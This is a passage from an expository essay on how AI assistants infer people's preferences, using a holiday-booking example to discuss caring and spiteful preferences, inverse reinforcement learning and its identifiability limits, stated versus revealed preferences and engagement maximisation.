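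Courtesy is a separate source of error. Suppose Ana books a week in the mountains with Ben. She may like the mountains best. She may prefer the coast but care enough about Ben to choose the mountains (with the values in the table, this requires a factor above 0.8). Or she may prefer the coast, get little pleasure from Ben's enjoyment, and think it rude to book the coast every year. This third motive resembles what Sen called commitment, acting for a reason other than one's own satisfaction, and it calls for a different response from the assistant. If Ana cares about Ben, she will still want the mountains when the assistant does the booking. If she was only being polite, she may be relieved when the assistant suggests the coast, because she didn't have to ask for it.

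When two people each choose what the other likes, an assistant can get their preferences backwards. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns booking their joint trips. Ana books cities because Ben likes them, and Ben books the coast because Ana likes it. An assistant that assumes each booking reflects the booker's own taste will conclude that Ana prefers cities and Ben prefers the coast. If it later plans a solo trip for each of them, it will send both to the wrong place, even though neither tried to mislead it.

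Whether such an error matters depends on the other numbers. If the assistant mistakes Ana's politeness for a love of the mountains, it will still book the right joint holiday if the mountains are worth 6 to her. If they are worth only 2, the coast has the higher sum, and she misses the better holiday. Her message about being happy anywhere doesn't help much, because it can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means that all three places are equally good for her and Ben's enjoyment decides, so she should want the city. A polite person who longed for the coast could also have written it.

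The assistant also cannot measure Ana's caring factor once and use it everywhere. She may be more generous when Ben will see the booking, for example. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences, Interdependent* notes that people's concern for others changes with how they see the decision, including how deserving the other person seems, how close they are and whether they can communicate. Researchers poorly understand how these influences interact.

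### Whether the agent should leave these wishes out

In his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi excludes wishes based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum of utilities, even if they would survive full information and careful reasoning. He argues that our duty to satisfy other people's wants rests on general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help her hurt another. In Ana's case, this changes a factor of -0.5 to zero, and the assistant books the mountains again. Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales" here.

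A filter of this kind would have spiteful wishes to remove. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research on people's willingness to make others worse off even when they also hurt themselves, using experiments such as money-burning games, in which players can destroy one another's money. Retaliation may not explain all such behavior. Baumann and Baumann (2025) point to experiments where people punish someone after the two have successfully cooperated. They argue that reciprocity can't always explain this, and that a model with both altruistic and spiteful motives can.

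Dworkin's filter also removes kind wishes. He argued that if a utilitarian counts external preferences, a person's chances depend on how much others like or respect him as well as on what people want for themselves. He called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving external preferences out undercounts the people who hold them.

Suppose the mountains are worth 4 to Ana instead of 6. If the assistant adds up only Ana's and Ben's own wellbeing, the coast wins by 10 to 9. If it also includes her caring factor of 0.5, the mountains win by 11.5 to 10. Yet even with her concern for Ben included, Ana prefers the coast, by 10 to 6.5. She loses it only because she cares about him. Russell discusses a similar case, in which the nicer of two people ends up with less wellbeing, and says that this person would be at peace with the result and would resist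 a transfer in his own favour. That is not true of Ana here, because the assistant adds Ben's wellbeing in full on top of the half that she already gives it, which is more weight than she would choose.

So a filter can protect generous people, but it can be criticised for replacing Ana's objective with one the designer prefers. She wants Ben to enjoy himself, and an assistant that ignores this is no longer pursuing what she wants. Dworkin did not think such wishes were bad in themselves. In a reply to readers in The New York Review of Books in July 1976, he wrote that nobody could be a liberal without some external preferences. He thought only that a utilitarian argument should not rest on their popularity. A welfare programme, for instance, can be justified by fairness whether or not the majority wants other people to receive it. This answer suits a government better than a holiday assistant.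 A government can appeal to fairness when it sets aside what people want for one another, but the assistant has little to guide it except what Ana and Ben want.

Filtering can produce a result when everyone would prefer a different one. Sen and Williams mention an example that Sen described more fully in 1970. A man would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a woman read it. The woman would most like him to read it, and her second choice is to read it herself. An agent that considers only what each wants to read gives her the book, though both would prefer that he had it. Sen and Williams treat such conflicts as a reason to doubt that unanimous preferences should always decide, because people may have rights over their own reading. That is a serious reason when a state makes the rule, but it is harder to see why an assistant should overrule two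 adults who have both told it what they would prefer.

Harsanyi's narrower filter avoids some of this, but someone still has to decide which wishes are hostile. If Ana resents Ben because he has chosen the last three holidays, her resentment is a complaint about fairness that the assistant should probably hear. Russell worries that pride and envy are so common, and perhaps so important to self-respect, that ignoring them could have unexpected effects.

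Envy is also hard to detect. In Russell's simplified formula, it increases the weight a person puts on her own wellbeing and reduces the weight she puts on the other person's by the same amount. Suppose Ana has a caring factor of 0.8 and an envy coefficient of 0.2. Her utility is then 1.2 times her own wellbeing plus 0.6 times Ben's. Since only the ratio affects her choices, she makes the same choices as someone with a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy. A filter that removed the envy would leave Ana with a factor of 0.8 and the other person with 0.5. Their choices can't show the designer this difference, so the designer has to assume how much of Ana's attitude is envy.

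The case for a filter is strongest when one principal wants to harm another. The agent works for Ben too, and he has no reason to accept an assistant that would spoil his holiday because Ana is angry with him. For affection, the designer could instead let the couple decide whether it should count. Either choice requires the assistant to estimate Ana's caring factor separately from her own taste. An assistant that skips this step will treat whatever she books for the two of them as her own taste, and so count her affection or spite in full.

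## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Trips that Ben books for himself don't involve Ana, so they should be the easiest evidence about his own taste. Suppose the assistant sees him book three solo weekends, and each time only two of the destinations still have rooms.

| Available | Ben books |
|---|---|
| Coast or mountains | Mountains |
| Mountains or city | Mountains |
| City or coast | City |

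Ben's true values in this example are 6 for the city, 5 for the mountains and 0 for the coast. He booked the mountains the second time because he had been there before and didn't think about it much. The assistant sees only his bookings, and the obvious conclusion from them is that he likes the mountains best, then the city, then the coast.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give three reasons for an agent to infer a person's reward function rather than copy what she does: the agent may have to do better than her, act in situations she never faced, or make its aim clear to others.

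### From choices to a reward function

The inference usually takes five steps.

1. The designer describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process with the reward function left out.
2. The agent records what the person does in each state. Over a long record, the frequencies converge on her policy.
3. The designer chooses a behaviour model, which predicts the policy of a person with any given reward function.
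4. The agent works out the predicted policy for each candidate reward function.
5. The agent raises the probability of candidates that fit the record and lowers the probability of the rest.

The earliest algorithms assumed in the third step that people act optimally. A common alternative makes better options more likely but not certain:

probability of choosing option *a* = exp(*β* × utility of *a*) / the sum of exp(*β* × utility) over all available options

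Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter *β* measures how reliably a person picks the best option. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. With a *β* of 1, Ben would choose the city over the mountains 73% of the time and the city over the coast 99.8% of the time. With a *β* of 0.2, those figures fall to 55% and 77%.

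When a decision has later consequences, the utility in the formula becomes the reward from the action plus the expected reward from acting optimally afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor of 0.9, for example, multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay.

A third standard model, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that people value reward but also prefer to keep their choices as random as possible. This makes them avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several connections would be slightly faster if nothing went wrong.

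The assistant can apply the exponential model to Ben's three bookings, with a *β* of 1 and two equally likely candidate sets of values. The first is his true values. The second swaps the top two, so that the mountains are worth 6 and the city 5. Taken together, the two bookings that involve the coast fit both candidates equally well. The other booking had a 27% chance under the first candidate and a 73% chance under the second, so the assistant gives the wrong candidate a probability of 73%. If Ben makes the same lazy choice four more times, that probability rises above 99%. The model assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, so it can explain a repeated mistake only as a preference.

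### Rewards that one environment cannot tell apart

Suppose instead that the behaviour model is exactly right and the record is unlimited. Several reward functions will still fit it.

Some of the differences between them are harmless when only one person is involved, such as the choice of zero and unit on Ben's scale. In the exponential model, doubling his utilities and halving *β* changes none of his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann, following a classification by Amin and Singh (2016), note that such changes leave a person's order of preference intact. But they matter when we add up several people's utilities, because a person who chooses reliably looks just like one who cares a lot.

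Other differences matter when circumstances change. Suppose the only way to the mountains is a scenic railway that goes nowhere else, and that Ben uses a discount factor of 0.9. He might value the week at 5 and the ride at nothing, or the ride at 4.5 and the week at nothing. He would make the same bookings either way. If a road to the mountains opens, he may drive there if he values the week, but he won't if he values only the ride.

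Chance creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose half of all weeks on the coast are sunny. If Ben is indifferent to the coast, he may value any week there at 0, or he may value a sunny week at 10 and a rainy one at -10. Since he can't choose the weather, his bookings show only the average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy, for a person who follows the causal entropy model in one known environment. Pick any number *v* for each state, to represent how good it is to be there. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and those values:

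reward for action *a* in state *s* = *λ* log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) - *γ* × expected *v* of the next state

In this formula, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, *γ* is the discount factor and *λ* measures how much she likes randomness. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function has 30 numbers, but the policy supplies only 20 independent ones because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

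Skalse and Abate show that, under both the exponential model and the causal entropy model with known parameters, all the reward functions that fit a policy differ only by shifts of reward between earlier and later steps, as in the railway example, or between chance outcomes, as in the weather example. These reward functions therefore rank every possible policy in the same order in the environment where the agent learned them, so the ambiguity does no harm there.

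If we assume people choose perfectly, their behaviour tells us less about their objectives. If all three destinations were always available, a perfectly rational Ben would always book the city. The assistant would learn his favourite but not whether he prefers the mountains to the coast, which it would need to know to find a compromise with Ana. Under the exponential model, Ben occasionally books the other two, and the assistant can infer which he prefers from how often he books each.

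Skalse and Abate prove a negative result for when the environment changes. If the transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single state, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as possible on their scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees small losses. In the weather example, values of 1,000 for a sunny week on the coast and -1,000 for a rainy one also average 0 when half the weeks are sunny. If the chance of sun rises to 51%, the average becomes 20, and an assistant that had settled on those values would send Ben to the coast instead of the city. An agent could rule out such implausibly strong preferences in advance, but it would be making an assumption about Ben, because his bookings are consistent with them.

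Observing behaviour in more environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently. They report that Amin and Singh reached a similar result for optimal behaviour in several suitably chosen environments, which determines the reward up to a constant and a scale. A deadline can also help, because people act differently as time runs out. Under the causal entropy model, those differences can determine the reward if the final reward is known and the available actions vary enough.

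This is encouraging for an assistant that sees Ben before and after the road opens, but the proof requires his exact policy in both environments and assumes that the behaviour model is correct. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policy can become large errors in the reward.

### Beliefs mistaken for desires

Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, as when Ben avoids the coast because he wrongly expects rain. An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs can even infer the opposite of her objective, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two missing tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand takes the money. If she wants to win and doubts that Bob has the tens, an observer who assumes she believes he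 has them would conclude that she wants to lose.

Alice may have called because she wants the money and expects to win, having worked out that Bob is unlikely to have two tens. Or she may have called because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish them, but an observer who draws a conclusion from that is already assuming a lot about how people work.

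*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models two common kinds of false belief as changes to the transition probabilities a person plans with. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Someone with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are.

The assistant can just as easily misjudge a person's patience. Suppose Ben takes a weekend away worth 6 to him now instead of a longer trip next year. If the assistant thinks he multiplies next year's rewards by 0.9, it will conclude that the longer trip is worth less than 6.7 to him. If he actually multiplies them by 0.5, the trip could be worth almost 12.

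Skalse and Abate work out which errors the exponential model tolerates.

| What the assistant has wrong | What it can still recover in that environment |
|---|---|
| Only the value of *β* | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The formula, though the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | The best policies, but perhaps not the ranking of the others |
| The transition probabilities | Not even the best policies, in general |
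| The discount factor | Not even the best policies, in general |

Under the first row, an agent that has to rank all policies correctly can be wrong about *β* and nothing else. The second row allows much more error, but Ben's habit violates its condition, because he books the mountains more often than the city when both are available. The assumption of perfect optimality allows no errors under either standard.

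The last two rows matter even when the error about the world is small. Skalse and Abate report that mild errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also prove that no continuous behaviour model, including the exponential one, guarantees that a slightly wrong policy gives a slightly wrong reward. This second result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who care about almost nothing and whose behaviour barely changes when their reward function reverses. A designer can reasonably leave such people out.

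These are worst cases, and an actual assistant may do better. But if the assistant has the wrong discount factor, collecting more of Ben's bookings will make it more confident in the wrong answer without correcting the discount factor.

### The argument that every objective fits

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the agent can't learn the behaviour model and the reward function together from behaviour alone, even with perfect data and a preference for simple explanations.

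A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function contains what she wants, and the planner contains everything that turns those wants into a policy, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. The planner is therefore a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if the planner, given that reward function, returns the policy she actually follows.

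Next, they assume the agent knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation. It can then predict her perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching her, so additional environments don't help here, although they did when the behaviour model was known.

For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that turns the first into the second, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The agent can't calculate how likely Ben's bookings are if he loves the coast until it has assigned probabilities to the planners he might have.

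This matters because the agent has to act. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent's policy earns, both measured by the person's true reward function. A result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, implies that for every policy the agent might choose, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant has to send Ben to one of two places, and his value for each lies somewhere between -1 and 1. If it picks one, its regret could be 2, which is the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret could still be 1. The bound concerns the worst case, so a sensible guess about Ben could do better, but without assumptions the assistant has no grounds for calling any guess sensible.

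When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, as when they draw a smooth curve through a set of points. That preference can't rule out every absurd pair here. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

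- The indifferent planner ignores the reward function and always returns the person's actual policy. The reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. The reward function gives -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

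Here is how they explain Ben's three bookings, alongside three other explanations.

| How Ben chooses | What Ben wants | What the assistant would do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better option, but goes back to a familiar place when it's close | City 6, mountains 5, coast 0 | Book the city |
| Always takes the better option | Mountains 6, city 5, coast 0 | Book the mountains |
| Makes these bookings whatever he wants (indifferent) | Nothing | Anything |
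| Takes the highest immediate reward (greedy) | To make exactly the bookings he makes | Copy him |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward (anti-greedy) | To avoid exactly the bookings he makes | The opposite of what he does |
| Takes the worse option, but goes back to a familiar place when it's close | City -6, mountains -5, coast 0 | Book the coast |

The three absurd pairs are so simple because a few instructions turn Ben's policy into any of them, for example by adding a reward function of zero. The policy itself can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more instructions to become a program for the policy.

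The simplest description of Ben may well include his tastes, since a few tastes can summarise many bookings. But the whole calculation, tastes included, can go inside the indifferent planner, which then returns the result while the official reward function stays at zero. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the whole program, regardless of which part we label "what Ben wants".

The last row of the table comes from a separate step, which takes any pair, reverses the sign of every reward, and has the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Preferring simpler programs therefore can't distinguish a Ben who loves the city from a Ben who hates it and systematically gets what he hates.

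Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgments about rationality, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain detailed information about people's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strongly this affects each person and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that the claim about complexity is a conjecture, and they support it mostly with qualitative arguments. The main conclusion does not depend on it, because even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would not favour it over them or over its own reversal.

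### Ways out of the argument

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable account of Ben takes one symbol and the absurd ones take millions. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that their result fails in such a language, and they restrict it to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as picking the option with the highest reward or reversing a sign. In most standard languages these take a line or two. What makes a language reasonable in general remains an open problem, so the theorem has a gap. But I doubt anyone can use the gap to avoid making assumptions about people. To design the special language, they would already have to know the reasonable account, so choosing that language would amount to assuming it.

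Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time would penalise the greedy pair, which has to recompute what Ben would do each time it scores an option, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair would still be as simple as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs. But an explanation could still divide the complexity between the two as required by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

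A better objection is that people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. If Ana heard about the three bookings, she might say that Ben would love a city weekend but never gets round to trying one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to Ana as well, so she must be relying on more than Ben's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. She adds what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People agree because they share many of these assumptions.

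This suggests answering the objection by giving the agent the assumptions that people already share. But people agree only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can alter how people assess their own values. An agent that learns from human judgments has to decide whose to use and when to ask. It also has to assume that someone saying "that was a mistake" is evidence of a mistake.

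I think the most promising objection is that behaviour isn't the only evidence. The theorem compares planners only by the policies they return, but a person also reaches her choices by some process. Armstrong and Mindermann return to the poker game and suppose that Alice runs one of two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she wanted the money. They add that this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so someone would have to establish what each of its states represents. Evidence about the process can therefore rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, but that evidence also has to be interpreted.

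### When irrational people are easier to read

By this argument, an agent cannot infer a person's objective from behaviour without making assumptions, but with the right assumptions, the person's mistakes can help it do so. Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a distorted sense of gains and losses. They gave an observer the correct model of each bias and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function. In 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every type of bias except the distortion of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person.

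This happens because rational people who want different things may behave identically. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, and otherwise went off the road to overtake. On average, planning fewer steps raised the probability the observer gave to the true reward function from about 25% to about 50%. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments, behaviour that follows the exponential model reveals the reward function completely, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. Ben's lapses between the mountains and the coast are informative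 for the same reason.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed the exponential model, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

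However, a roughly correct model of the bias was often enough. Observers that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those that assumed the exponential model, and so did observers that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. This is compatible with the proof that even a slightly wrong discount factor removes any guarantee, because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case among reward functions that fit the behaviour, while Chan and colleagues measure average performance over a limited set. For a holiday assistant, average performance is probably the better guide, provided the assistant's list of candidate reward functions is realistic.

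All of these people were simulated, and most of the environments were tiny. Chan and colleagues say they did not use volunteers because scoring an inference about a real person requires knowing her true reward function, which they would have to infer using assumptions about her biases.

### When the person did not look closely

Much of today's evidence about what people want comes from comparisons. Developers of language models show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit scores to the answers using the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option version of the exponential model. Under this model, an even split in people's choices implies that the two answers are about equally good.

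Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also mean that people failed to notice the difference. Some comparisons are hard because the options are close, and others because an important difference is hidden. To separate these cases, the model adds two quantities to the usual formula:

log-odds of choosing the first option = default + attention × difference in value

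The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The default is a tendency to choose one option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its place on the screen. Attention measures how much the true difference in value between the options affects the choice, and it can vary from one comparison to the next.

Suppose three hotels, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Ana. C looks shabby in its photos, so she easily sees that B is better. A is better than B because it's quiet at night, but she notices this only if she reads the reviews. Over many comparisons, she chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. She is right more often than not about every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. Her choices make A look barely better than C and B look far better than C, and the model's fitted scores are a compromise among all three comparisons.

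Neither more comparisons nor a more flexible statistical model will fix this. Xing proves that any set of values for the hotels fits the choices if the defaults are free to vary. Without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on every pair still fit, because some level of attention for each pair will reproduce the observed choices. The assistant could then learn that Ana prefers the coast to the mountains but not how strongly, and the best joint booking depends on the strength of her preference.

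This is a narrower version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Here the planner has a plausible form, rather than being any conceivable function, and only the defaults and the attention are unknown. Even so, behaviour does not determine the reward.

When attention is low, the agent needs more comparisons to establish which option is better, even if it knows how low attention is. The number needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention requires about four times as many comparisons.

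There is some evidence of the pattern in real data. If a single score per option explained people's choices, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. It could also come from combining different voters and questions, so it doesn't show that attention was the cause.

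The second dataset is more useful for designing an assistant because it includes response times. In a perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

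An assistant could likewise record how long Ana hesitates between two hotels. But the evidence comes from judging angles, and choosing a hotel may work differently. Ana could also be slow because her phone rang. A quick answer may mean that the better hotel was obvious or that she didn't read the reviews.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Assuming that Ben is rational rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed explanations of his bookings. It doesn't rule out the greedy one, because a person who only wants to make exactly the bookings he makes is perfectly rational. To rule that out, the assistant needs an assumption about rewards, for instance that a city weekend is worth the same to Ben whatever else was available. Together, the two assumptions give the sensible but wrong result in the second row of the table, that he likes the mountains best. To reach the first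 row, the assistant also has to know that he tends to go back to familiar places and that this tendency isn't part of what he wants.

The assistant can check some of what it needs to know without deciding what counts as a mistake. It can ask Ben what weather he expects on the coast, which helps identify his beliefs. It can also compare his bookings before and after prices change, which helps distinguish between rewards that would explain his behaviour equally well in a single environment.

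Ben's biases are harder to infer. One approach is to study people when their goal is known. If Ben's employer asks him to find the cheapest flight and he keeps choosing the airline he used last time, the assistant learns something about how he makes choices. It then has to assume that he makes the same kind of mistake on holiday. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behaviour model and the reward function in separate steps. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited, and Shah and colleagues attributed this to their deep-learning model.

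Another approach starts with the exponential model and uses data to adjust it towards a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. Starting from that model rules out the strangest planners, but it also favours explanations in which people mostly get what they want. That may be the wrong starting point for Ben, who smokes but wants to quit.

None of this shows whether returning to a familiar place is a mistake. Some people go back to the same village every summer because they love knowing the baker, and others because they never got round to looking elsewhere. Both kinds of people can make the same bookings and hesitate just as long before making them. Ben could tell the assistant which kind he is, but the assistant would then have to decide when to believe him over his bookings.

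## When what people say conflicts with what they do

Suppose Ben tells the assistant that he would rather spend a weekend in a city than in the mountains. But he went to the mountains on each of his last three trips, when rooms were available in both places. The assistant can book only one holiday, and Ben's stated preference conflicts with his past choices.

What people say often conflicts with what they do. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did, so intentions account for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. But words and deeds often agree too. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers engaged less with videos they said had left them dissatisfied than with other videos.

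### Why words and deeds diverge

People may know what they like but not put it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

Some apparent conflicts come from the way the observer measures what people asked for. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, such as being factual or creative, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who cared more about a quality did not give higher scores to answers that had more of it as measured from the text, but they did favour answers from models that other participants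 perceived as strong on that quality. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their scores. So if Ana asks for a quiet hotel and then books one beside a main road, she may not have contradicted herself. The hotel may have thick windows, and the assistant may have measured quiet by the distance to the road.

People also say what makes them look good. Ben may say "city" because his friends admire people who go to museums.

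Impulsiveness can keep people from doing what they sincerely intend to do. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity*, a systematic review, describes six studies in which people's intentions changed their behaviour, but how much depended on how impulsive they were. One of the studies looked at people who intended to stop taking illegal drugs.

The evidence on habit is weaker. In theory, a strong habit overrides intention, and many studies of exercise appear to confirm this. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* points out that these studies include few people with a strong habit and a weak intention, and that almost nobody exercises without meaning to. The apparent effect may therefore be a statistical artefact. Buying cigarettes at the same kiosk every morning takes less effort than going for a run, so habit could still matter more for Ben's smoking than for exercise.

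Finally, people usually give up nothing when they state a preference. They tend to overstate how much they would pay for something, which *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* calls hypothetical bias. An assistant can't correct for this by reducing every stated value, because people sometimes understate what they would pay. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical.

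Statements that reflect strong intentions deserve more trust, because strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones and change less over time (Conner and Norman, 2022, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*). If Ben has talked for five years about seeing Vienna, the assistant should give that more weight than a remark he made yesterday.

### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

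A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away, but the host might conclude that she loves them and refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people on online platforms. In the model, the platform's objective is to make its users happy, not to profit, but it observes only how long they stay.

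In the model, a user views one item after another, and two systems control whether she continues. System 2, her considered self, gets an average value of *v* from each item while she is still interested, and would get *W* from spending the time elsewhere. After each item, she is still interested with probability *q*. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive System 1, and she continues to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content.

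Her session therefore has two phases. She stays interested for 1/(1 - *q*) items on average and gains *v* - *W* from each. After that she gains nothing from the content, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 - *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives:

considered utility = (*v* - *W*)/(1 - *q*) - *pW*/(1 - *p*)

session length = 1/(1 - *q*) + *p*/(1 - *p*)

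System 2 foresees all this, so she stays away if her expected utility is negative. Moreishness makes sessions longer but lowers her utility, while holding her interest longer increases both session length and utility. Suppose Ana watches travel videos with a *v* of 1.5 and a *W* of 1.

| Change to the videos | *p* | *q* | Videos watched | Considered utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
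| They hold her interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3 |
| They become more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| They become as moreish as she will tolerate | 0.71 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |

A platform that sees only that she watched six videos can't tell the second row from the third. If the platform can change only moreishness, maximising session length drives her utility to zero, because as long as she gains anything from visiting, it can keep her a little longer. If it increases moreishness any further, she stops visiting, so engagement in its data rises steadily and then collapses.

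A moderate amount of moreishness can leave Ana better off if more moreish videos are also more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when a short one would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A holiday assistant probably comes close to meeting the first condition, since few people book an extra week on impulse, but an assistant that orders late-night snacks does not.

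A few survey answers can show how far to trust the behaviour. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults scrolled through a mock news feed for one minute and divided a budget of coins among types of content to show what they wanted to see. The researchers looked for people who engaged with low-quality news despite giving it one coin or none.

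Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the considered self is the true one. Someone who thinks Ana's pleasure in a sixth video has some value would measure her utility differently.

### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

Ellis and Huang compared the two kinds of evidence in an experiment with 267 people. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Two were easy, five were hard, and six tested for violations of expected utility like those Allais described. The subject then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She had to spend at least a minute writing and could look at her earlier choices as she wrote. Later she made 13 new choices herself.

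For each subject, the researchers set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received her first 13 choices and the other her instruction. Both predicted her new choices, and her bonus could depend on either agent's decisions or on her own. The researchers also tested agents given other information.

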